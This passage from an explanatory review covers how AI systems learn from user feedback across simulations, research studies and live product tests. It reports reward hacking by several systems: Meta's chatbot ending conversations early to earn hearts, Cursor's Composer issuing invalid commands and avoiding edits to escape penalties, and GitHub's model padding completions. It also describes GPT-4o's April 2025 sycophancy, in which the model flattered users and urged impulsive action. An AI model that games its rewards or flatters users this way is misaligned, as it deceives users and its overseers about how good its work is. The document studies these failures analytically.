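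The researcher Jessica Dai has proposed giving the public a role in testing AI as well. In *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop she ran in Berkeley that August, she starts from the idea that people have important things to say about their experiences with AI but decision-makers rarely listen. She proposes turning the public's reports into evaluations, because evaluations can influence consequential decisions. This "public feedback" would not automatically retrain a model, so developers or regulators would still have to act on it.

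Much of the essay is about who counts as the public. One option is to study users. Dai has analysed posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and the AI Observatory project collects real conversations with chatbots. These records show how people use AI, but leave out people who do not use it. They also rarely show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards.

Researchers who recruit participants can ask about motives and outcomes, but the setting is less natural. Pay also affects who takes part. Dai notes that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Polls can reach people who do not use AI, but Dai considers polls suitable only for rough judgements. Such judgements can still be informative. Polls presented at the workshop found that AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative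 sample of Americans was generally negative.

Another option is to let anyone submit a report. This could uncover problems researchers had not thought to ask about. But the number of reports would not measure how common a problem is, because people with the time, confidence and knowledge to complain would send more of them.

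## Simulated and recorded use: learning from users over many rounds

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once, or for a few rounds with paid raters. A product that learns from its users could update itself every night for years, with nobody checking what it learns. The few researchers who have tested such long feedback loops mostly simulated the users. Others study how much a model can learn from recorded conversations between real people and chatbots.

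### Why many rounds differ from one

When a model trains on its own attempts in a loop, each update changes the model that produces the next attempts. Training on a badly chosen attempt therefore makes later attempts worse too, much as a small preference builds up over repeated rounds of curation.

This can happen even if the judge who chooses the lessons is equally accurate throughout. Suppose that a judge accepts 90 per cent of a model's successful attempts and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of its failures. The share of failures among the lessons then depends on how good the model is:

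| Attempts that succeed | Failures among the accepted lessons |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 68% |

If a few bad lessons lower the model's success rate from 50 to 20 per cent, the share of failures in its next lessons rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A model that improves gets lessons with fewer failures. Early rounds can therefore affect whether the model keeps improving or keeps getting worse.

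Updates can also erase old skills, because new training changes weights that those skills depend on. InstructGPT became worse at translation in this way. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, traces research on such forgetting back to the 1980s and lists the usual defences. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If some of the old examples were bad, mixing them in also preserves old mistakes.

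### A model that retrains every night

Kongsilp simulated an assistant that works by day and retrains each night on the attempts a judge accepts. The study covers 127 runs of up to a year, using versions of the Qwen3 model with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model read a shopping request, searched for a product and bought it. A program then scored the purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the request. The model attempted 30 requests a day, and Kongsilp regularly tested it on 50 others that it never trained on.

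The first experiment compared ways of judging attempts, with up to five runs each. One judge used the program's score and accepted any attempt that earned at least half marks. A real product would not have this information, so these runs show the best that could be expected. Their scores rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and averaged 63 on day 14, while models that never trained scored 14.

Models that judged their own attempts improved almost as fast but then got worse. They averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14 when they did not see the user's reaction, and 45 and 23 when they did. In a separate set of year-long runs, models that judged themselves while seeing the user's words peaked at about 52 on day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The one year-long run with true outcomes ended at 61.

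To test whether forgetting caused the decline, Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some of them meant to protect earlier learning. Scores fell with all four, and even the best lost more than a quarter of its peak score. Retries might also explain part of the gap between the runs with true outcomes and the others. In all the other runs, the model could retry a rejected attempt and train on the comparison between the two. Kongsilp did not test true outcomes with retries or self-judging without them.

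### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to classify, from the user's reaction, whether the attempt had succeeded. This classifier stayed fixed during each run, so the learning model could not change how it was judged. With simulated users who reacted in a few plain phrases, the first version averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging in the same experiment.

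The next simulated users behaved more like real ones. Some gave vague replies or moved on without comment, and some thanked the assistant after it had failed. Kongsilp built a second reader for them, trained on about 48,000 reactions that a larger model had labelled. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

Each collapsed run had trained that night on one to three failures for which the user had politely thanked the assistant. In one of these failures, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score. Runs with a reader collected at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up much of the training.

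A third version scored a reaction only if it first judged the reaction to be a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. It also recognised fewer genuine approvals, accepting 59 per cent of plain ones instead of 70. This test favours the new version, because Kongsilp wrote its labelling guide after seeing the second version fail and included an example almost identical to one of the failures.

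Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 for runs with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one case on the first night in which a user politely gave up. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30. By day 60 they scored between 9 and 22, no better than self-judging, while runs with true outcomes still averaged 62.

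The cause of the fade is unknown. No more than a tenth of the four runs' lessons were failures, but these runs received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs with true outcomes. The shortage of lessons does not obviously explain the fade by itself, because runs with the first reader kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Repetition may have contributed. Each night's training used the 150 most recent steps from accepted attempts, and an attempt took three or four steps, so a lesson stayed in training for about three weeks at two lessons a day but only about two days at 20 a day. Kongsilp proposes limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would test the effects of shortage and repetition together.

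### When the user cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a test of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, the customer sees only the conversation, not the company's database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and Kongsilp used the stricter reader to choose the lessons. Of the conversations this reader accepted, 80 per cent were failures. In one failure, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

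The reader had correctly identified these customers as satisfied, but the customers were wrong about what had happened, so a better reader would not have helped. For such tasks, a developer needs other evidence of success, such as a check of the database.

Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average exam result fell from 23 to 4 per cent when it learned from customers' reactions, and from 23 to 13 per cent when it learned from true outcomes. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent is not statistically significant. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the result was 35 per cent after learning from true outcomes and 2 per cent after learning from reactions.

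The decline with true outcomes suggests that even perfect feedback can narrow the range of tasks a model does well. About three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, which the models were best at. Airline results rose from 28 to 35 per cent, while results on phone support, which the model never practised, fell from 32 to 10 per cent. Learning only from successes tends to give a model more practice at what it can already do. Kongsilp did not test whether a more balanced choice of old lessons would prevent this, or run an untrained model on this benchmark for comparison.

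### How much bad lessons explain

Kongsilp compared 97 two-week WebShop runs that had learned at least one lesson. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually had lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce more failures to learn from. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Among self-judging runs, the share of failures only weakly separated the good runs from the bad.

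The first night gives better evidence of cause, because every run starts at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above.

On WebShop, the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something in 19 per cent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99 per cent. Their purchases matched the requests no better, with an average score of 67 before training and 63 after. These figures account for almost the whole rise in the overall score from 13 to 62. A few examples can teach or destroy such a simple habit, and more varied skills might be less fragile. Larger models might also judge themselves better,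 and real users may be more or less polite than simulated ones.

### Learning through memory

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores lessons as written notes, which the model searches during later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this approach on 97 banking tasks from τ-Knowledge, a newer benchmark in the same series as τ²-bench. A simulated customer asked for help, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every task four times. After an attempt, an agent with memory wrote a rule for handling that kind of situation.

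The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. One indicated only whether the agent had succeeded. The other also included the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Feedback stored in memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Success or failure only | 10.3% | not tested |
| Correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

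Corrections helped Mistral Large solve 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory, while being told only whether it had succeeded helped it solve five. However, after solving a task with corrections, it solved the same task again on the next attempt 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

Because the tasks were repeated, the agents might have just stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue against this by showing that one model's notes also helped another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts with Claude's notes, and Claude in 31.4 per cent with Mistral's. But both models were tested on the tasks that had produced the notes. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the others, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. The rules therefore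 helped mainly when a task was repeated. That is useful to a help desk that often receives the same requests, but it does not show that the agents became better at banking tasks in general.

A program checked the final state of the bank's database both to give feedback and to measure success, so the feedback was always right. The researchers did not test how feedback from polite but mistaken customers would have affected the notes. They ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

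Memory systems can forget too. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60 per cent of its facts. Written notes still have a practical advantage over changed weights, because a person can read a faulty rule and delete it.

### Planning over successive releases

A feedback loop can also form without a developer planning it, when people share a chatbot's good answers online and a later model trains on them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze.

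They gave Qwen3 4B 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A program discarded the plans that did not work and kept the shortest working plan found so far for each puzzle. They then trained the next version on these plans. After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles rose by 196 per cent for blocks and Sokoban and by 401 per cent for rovers. Later versions also found longer plans. In the blocks puzzles, most of the original model's plans had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth version found many with up to 35.

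Most of the gain came from selecting which plans to train on. The original model solved 52 of the blocks puzzles, and the fifth version solved 154. When the researchers trained on the model's attempts without selecting them, the fifth version solved only 79, even though it had 4,017 training examples, compared with 356 when they selected plans. The selected plans came from every earlier round, which helps protect old skills. The researchers saw no sign of model collapse in up to ten rounds.

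The models were tested on the same puzzles they were trained on, so the study cannot show how well they would do on new ones. But memorised answers do not fully explain the gains, because the fifth version still failed on at least 200 of the 356 blocks puzzles whose plans it had trained on.

The checking program stood in for users and never accepted a plan that failed, so these loops resemble Kongsilp's runs with true outcomes. Real users may share an answer because it is funny or agrees with them. Corrêa and colleagues proved that training only on accepted answers is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for all others. They warn that this reward, which no developer has written down or checked, could work against a model's safety training, but they did not test this.

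### How much feedback recorded conversations contain

Recorded conversations show how real people react. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. These were WildChat, which offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for the records, and LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots. Users gave feedback in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

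These figures probably overstate how common feedback is. Every conversation had at least two user messages, so the sample leaves out people who stopped after one answer. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had labelled only messages containing feedback.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect this feedback automatically, but it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better. Human labellers agreed with one another fairly well.

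Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then used the conversations to train two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. The other methods trained the models on new answers written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex ones. The table shows the results for WildChat.

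| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

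Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which can be done without feedback. Using the content of complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

### Learning from follow-up messages

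Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both labelling the feedback and writing new answers. Their method compares how likely the model finds each word (more precisely, each token) of the original answer with and without the user's next message in view. The training signal for a word is

ln P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) − ln P(word, given the conversation)

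Suppose a model begins a work email with "Hey", and the user asks for something more formal. If the model assigned "Hey" a probability of 0.20 before seeing the request and 0.02 after seeing it, the training signal is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. Training then makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails, even before a user asks for a formal tone. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are usually similar, so the model learns little.

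The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval and IFEval and became slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

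The conversations were real, but no people judged the improvement. The training also used a fixed set of old conversations with other models, so it does not show what would happen if the updated model talked to users and trained again.

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied continual updates with simulated users. A model learned a user's preferred writing style within about 50 exchanges and switched styles when the preference was reversed. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones. In each test, a single language model both simulated the user and judged the result. These simulations suggest that new preferences need not erase old ones, but they do not test polite failures. The researchers also warn that the method cannot distinguish a helpful user from one steering the model towards unsafe behaviour.

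### Limiting what each lesson changes

A user's complaint may apply to many conversations or only to the current task. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and sort them into three kinds. A factual correction supplies something any good answer needed, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is a matter of taste, so a second adapter learns when such a change would suit the task. A request for an unrelated poem gives the model no information about its earlier answer.

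The model itself does this sorting. In real conversations from WildFB, a dataset drawn from WildChat, Qwen3-8B put 19 per cent of the parts in the first group, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the third. Treating matters of taste as general rules made the trained model worse. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 69.7 on IFEval with the full method, compared with 67.6 when both kinds of lesson changed its default behaviour.

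The study also shows how much simulations can overstate a method's performance. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback identified a problem and was relevant, specific and actionable. The feedback passed all four checks in 97.0 per cent of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4 per cent of tasks with real ones. Matching the types of task in the two datasets hardly narrowed the gap.

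Training on simulated feedback with this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which learns from the whole follow-up message, reached only 49.6 in the same test. Four memory systems scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below the untrained model. The test did not include Tablan and colleagues' memory system, but the result is another reason to doubt that gains on repeated tasks carry over to new ones.

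To test repeated learning, Li and colleagues trained a model on one half of the tasks, collected simulated feedback on its answers to the other half and trained it again. Scores rose after both rounds. Two rounds are too few to rule out the kind of decline Kongsilp saw, since self-judging also looked successful at first. Li and colleagues measured all the improvements with automatic benchmarks and language models.

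### Repeated learning from real users

Few studies follow real people over many rounds. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model improved over long deployments in which it inferred from people's replies whether its earlier actions had worked, without anyone labelling the data. The researchers built a special task so that they could afford to run the experiment, and their models specialised in that task.

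Programmers give a different kind of evidence when they edit a suggestion, because they need the code to work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from what programmers finally wrote where it had offered a suggestion. Another model shortens this code to a suitable length and filters out doubtful examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

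This improvement reflects users' own behaviour, which makes it more relevant to real products than a benchmark score. Part of the rise could have come from the tool learning to hold back unwanted suggestions. But the share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The monthly figures do not isolate the effect of repeated feedback, because the team was also improving how it selected and filtered the data. Final code can also contain quick fixes that a programmer would not want the tool to repeat.

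## Live products: randomised tests and failures after release

An A/B test can isolate the effect of feedback, which Tencent's monthly figures could not do. The company assigns users to versions at random, so a clear difference between two large groups comes from the versions and not from the people or the season. Several companies have published A/B tests of systems trained on their users' reactions. How much each test can show depends on what the company measured and for how long.

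### Asking viewers of Facebook Reels

Facebook Reels is a feed of short videos. Its ranking system uses past behaviour to predict how likely a viewer is to take actions such as liking or sharing each video. In January 2026 Meta said it had added direct questions to this system. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests.

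The survey collects thousands of answers a day, which is very few for a feed of this size. Meta therefore left the main ranking system in place and trained a small second model on the answers. Its inputs include the main system's predictions, such as the chance that the viewer will like the video, and other information about the viewer and the video. The model learns which combinations of these inputs are associated with real interest. Meta gives more weight to answers from people under-represented among respondents, and reduces the five-point scale to a yes or a no.

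Once trained, the small model can estimate an answer for any viewer and any video, including viewers who never saw the survey. The ranking system then moves a video up slightly if the estimate is high and down if it is low. The system still uses behaviour as feedback, and the survey helps it interpret that behaviour.

Meta compared the new model with the rule it had previously used to infer interest. The new model made correct predictions 71.5 per cent of the time, up from 59.5 per cent with the old rule. When it predicted that a video matched a viewer's interests, it was right 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent. It also identified 66.1 per cent of the matching videos, up from 45.4 per cent.

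The old rule was a weak baseline. Together, these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. Always answering "no" would therefore have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the rule, though it would have found no matching videos. A harder test would compare the survey model with an equally sophisticated one trained only on behaviour.

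The A/B test, on more than 10 million users, is stronger evidence. With the new model, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. These are relative changes, so a 5.4 per cent rise would take the share of high ratings from, for example, 39 per cent to about 41 per cent.

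The same survey provided the training data and the measure of success. Viewers in the test judged the videos for themselves and could have given the new selection low marks, so the result is not circular. But the test would not have revealed a flaw in the survey question. If people said that celebrity quarrels matched their interests but later regretted the hour they spent watching them, the model would learn to show more quarrels and the ratings would still rise. The figures for engagement and rule violations are separate checks, but neither measures regret.

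### Interest, satisfaction and the intention to return

In another Meta study, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well survey answers predict whether a viewer will come back to watch videos the next day. They asked viewers in 18 countries one of three questions about a video and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question.

| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
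|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Adding whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 78.0% |
| Adding how well it matched the viewer's interests | 78.2% |
| Adding how likely the viewer was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

The question about interests, the one Reels uses, added almost nothing to what users' behaviour had already shown. This does not contradict the Reels test, in which Meta says retention improved. A person's answer about one video may do little to predict whether they return the next day, but better choices of videos throughout the feed could still bring people back.

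Bakhshi and colleagues also trained a ranking model on the intention to return and ran an A/B test for 14 days. The number of sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Viewers skipped fewer videos and reported less content. The researchers acknowledge that a 14-day test cannot establish long-run value for users. The question about returning is also a weak measure of value, because people who struggle to put down their phones may correctly expect to return the next day. Their answers help the platform predict traffic whether or not the visits benefit them.

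Survey results also depend on who gets the chance to answer. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of viewers respond, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears only after seven seconds or half the video. People who swipe away immediately, probably the least satisfied, never see it. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this gap by showing their surveys at random, whether or not the viewer had skipped the video.

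Kuaishou gives the survey answers their own small set of weights so that clicks and viewing times don't swamp them. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

### Love reactions to Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train the chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs-up clicks partly because new users who gave hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week.

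The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores closely tracked changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests (correlation 0.95). But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely reward them.

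They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight given to hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
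| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a rise of 28 per cent means about 280 more of them per million messages. The statistical test treated every message as independent, but Meta had assigned users, rather than individual messages, to the test groups. One user who gives hearts freely can account for many messages, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. The larger effect would almost certainly remain statistically significant after a correction, but the smaller one might not, since its published margin already runs from just under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

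Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent for the middle version and 16 per cent for the strongest. These percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores count. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a moderate loss. A reward model estimated this loss, and nobody asked the users how helpful they found each version.

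The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations before users had finished, and it said goodbye after every message from someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

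The experiment isolates the effect of the feedback unusually well because nothing else in the training changed. It shows that the same reactions can make a chatbot both better liked and less helpful. But it covers only one round of training, so it does not show whether the goodbyes would have become more common if Meta had collected new hearts and trained again. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to screen new versions, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

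### Clicks on advertisements

Meta also offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on the text they type, and they decide which to use. Meta had trained the tool's language model to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads, some written by a larger model and some by contractors. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested whether training the model on readers' clicks would improve it.

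For years, some advertisers had tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture and audience. The researchers compared these texts and treated the one with more clicks per view as preferred. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train the language model, with penalties for long texts and for drifting too far from the starting model. Readers were not deliberately rating the texts, but thousands of them could contribute to the judgement of a single text.

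The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. The control group kept a model trained only to imitate examples, which is close to purely data-driven training. Advertisers with the new model received 6.7 per cent more clicks per view, with clicks on about 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent for the control group. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 13 per cent.

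Better suggestions from the new model may not explain the whole increase in click rate. Advertisers with the new model also created more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed the same. Facebook shows the variations that perform best, so having more to choose from could have raised the click rate even if the average text was no better. This makes little difference to an advertiser, but it matters for judging what the feedback taught the model.

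Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, which are what most advertisers want, rather than clicks, but purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. Neither clicks nor purchases measure whether the text was accurate or whether the reader was glad to have clicked. The researchers trained the model in a single round on old records, and suggest feeding the results of its own ads into later rounds. That would create a feedback loop, with the risks that come from repeated selection.

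### Coding tools that update within hours

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, already runs such a loop. According to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, it now has a new name, Grok Build. Its first loop trained Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

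0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is unlikely to be right. Cursor released a new version to users and collected their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours, so that the model learned from responses to its current behaviour.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so if usage stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

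Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks, such as finding a bug and changing several files. Its developers can release an improved version about every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from real sessions, convert users' responses into rewards, adjust the model's weights and run the new version through a set of tests. They release it only if the tests show no significant decline. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

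| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The developers give no sample sizes or margins of error. Shorter waits could also have made some programmers less irritable, so complaints could have fallen even if the code did not improve. Edits that stay in the code, as measured at Tencent, are better evidence than complaints.

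Kongsilp's simulated assistant also learned from its users in frequent rounds, and many of the simulation's runs collapsed. Cursor's loop differs in at least two ways that may protect it. One misleading reaction has little influence among billions of tokens, and a damaged version should fail the tests before it reaches users. Live feedback is also only part of Composer's training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, with rewards based on the quality of the solution.

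Composer still found ways to exploit its rewards. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid instructions, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The developers noticed it was editing less and less and changed the reward.

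Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among live users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. But in both of their examples, it did not. The developers noticed the drop in editing by monitoring the system, so this kind of loop still depends on people looking for problems that the reward misses.

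According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its rival product, Copilot. That measure can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters remain in the code. When it trained a newer model by reinforcement learning, an early version padded its completions with unnecessary comments, and the company had to add a penalty for them.

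### Hostile users: Tay and BlenderBot 3

The users in these tests mostly wanted the product to work. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after groups of users provoked it into posting abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. Repeating a message requires no learning, although people often cite Tay as a system that learned abuse from the public. Microsoft did not explain in its apology how much of Tay's behaviour came from earlier conversations.

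Meta took a more cautious approach with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could rate its replies, and Meta planned to use the ratings in later training. Within days the chatbot was making offensive and false statements. Because they appeared so soon after its release, these statements are more likely to have come from its original training and the web pages it searched than from users' feedback. Han and colleagues mention its successor, BlenderBot 3x, as an early example of a chatbot trained on users' ratings and written criticism. Its developers tried to make it learn from helpful users and ignore those trying to provoke it.

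Collecting feedback first and training later gives developers time to remove malicious messages, but it protects less against sincere feedback that rewards the wrong thing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this second problem with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. An update to the model combined changes to its use of feedback, its memory and its data. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own.

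The update then did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company decided that a few testers' impressions did not outweigh the good results with users, and it released the update.

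OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback probably contributed to the fault, and it also helped to reveal it.

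A later account differs from OpenAI's on what the company knew. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that this version, known internally as "HH", won its A/B tests because users came back more often, but that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than the doubts of people who had used the model.

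### What caused the failure

In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious in a longer account published on 2 May. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and so tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI said that the thumbs data had probably amplified this shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

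The explanation is plausible. Studies of raters have found the same preference for agreement, and Meta's experiment with hearts shows how a new reward can weaken the old ones. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three versions of Meta's chatbot. But when hearts had a weight of 0.3, helpfulness's share of the total weight fell from 70 to 54 per cent, and the helpfulness score fell too.

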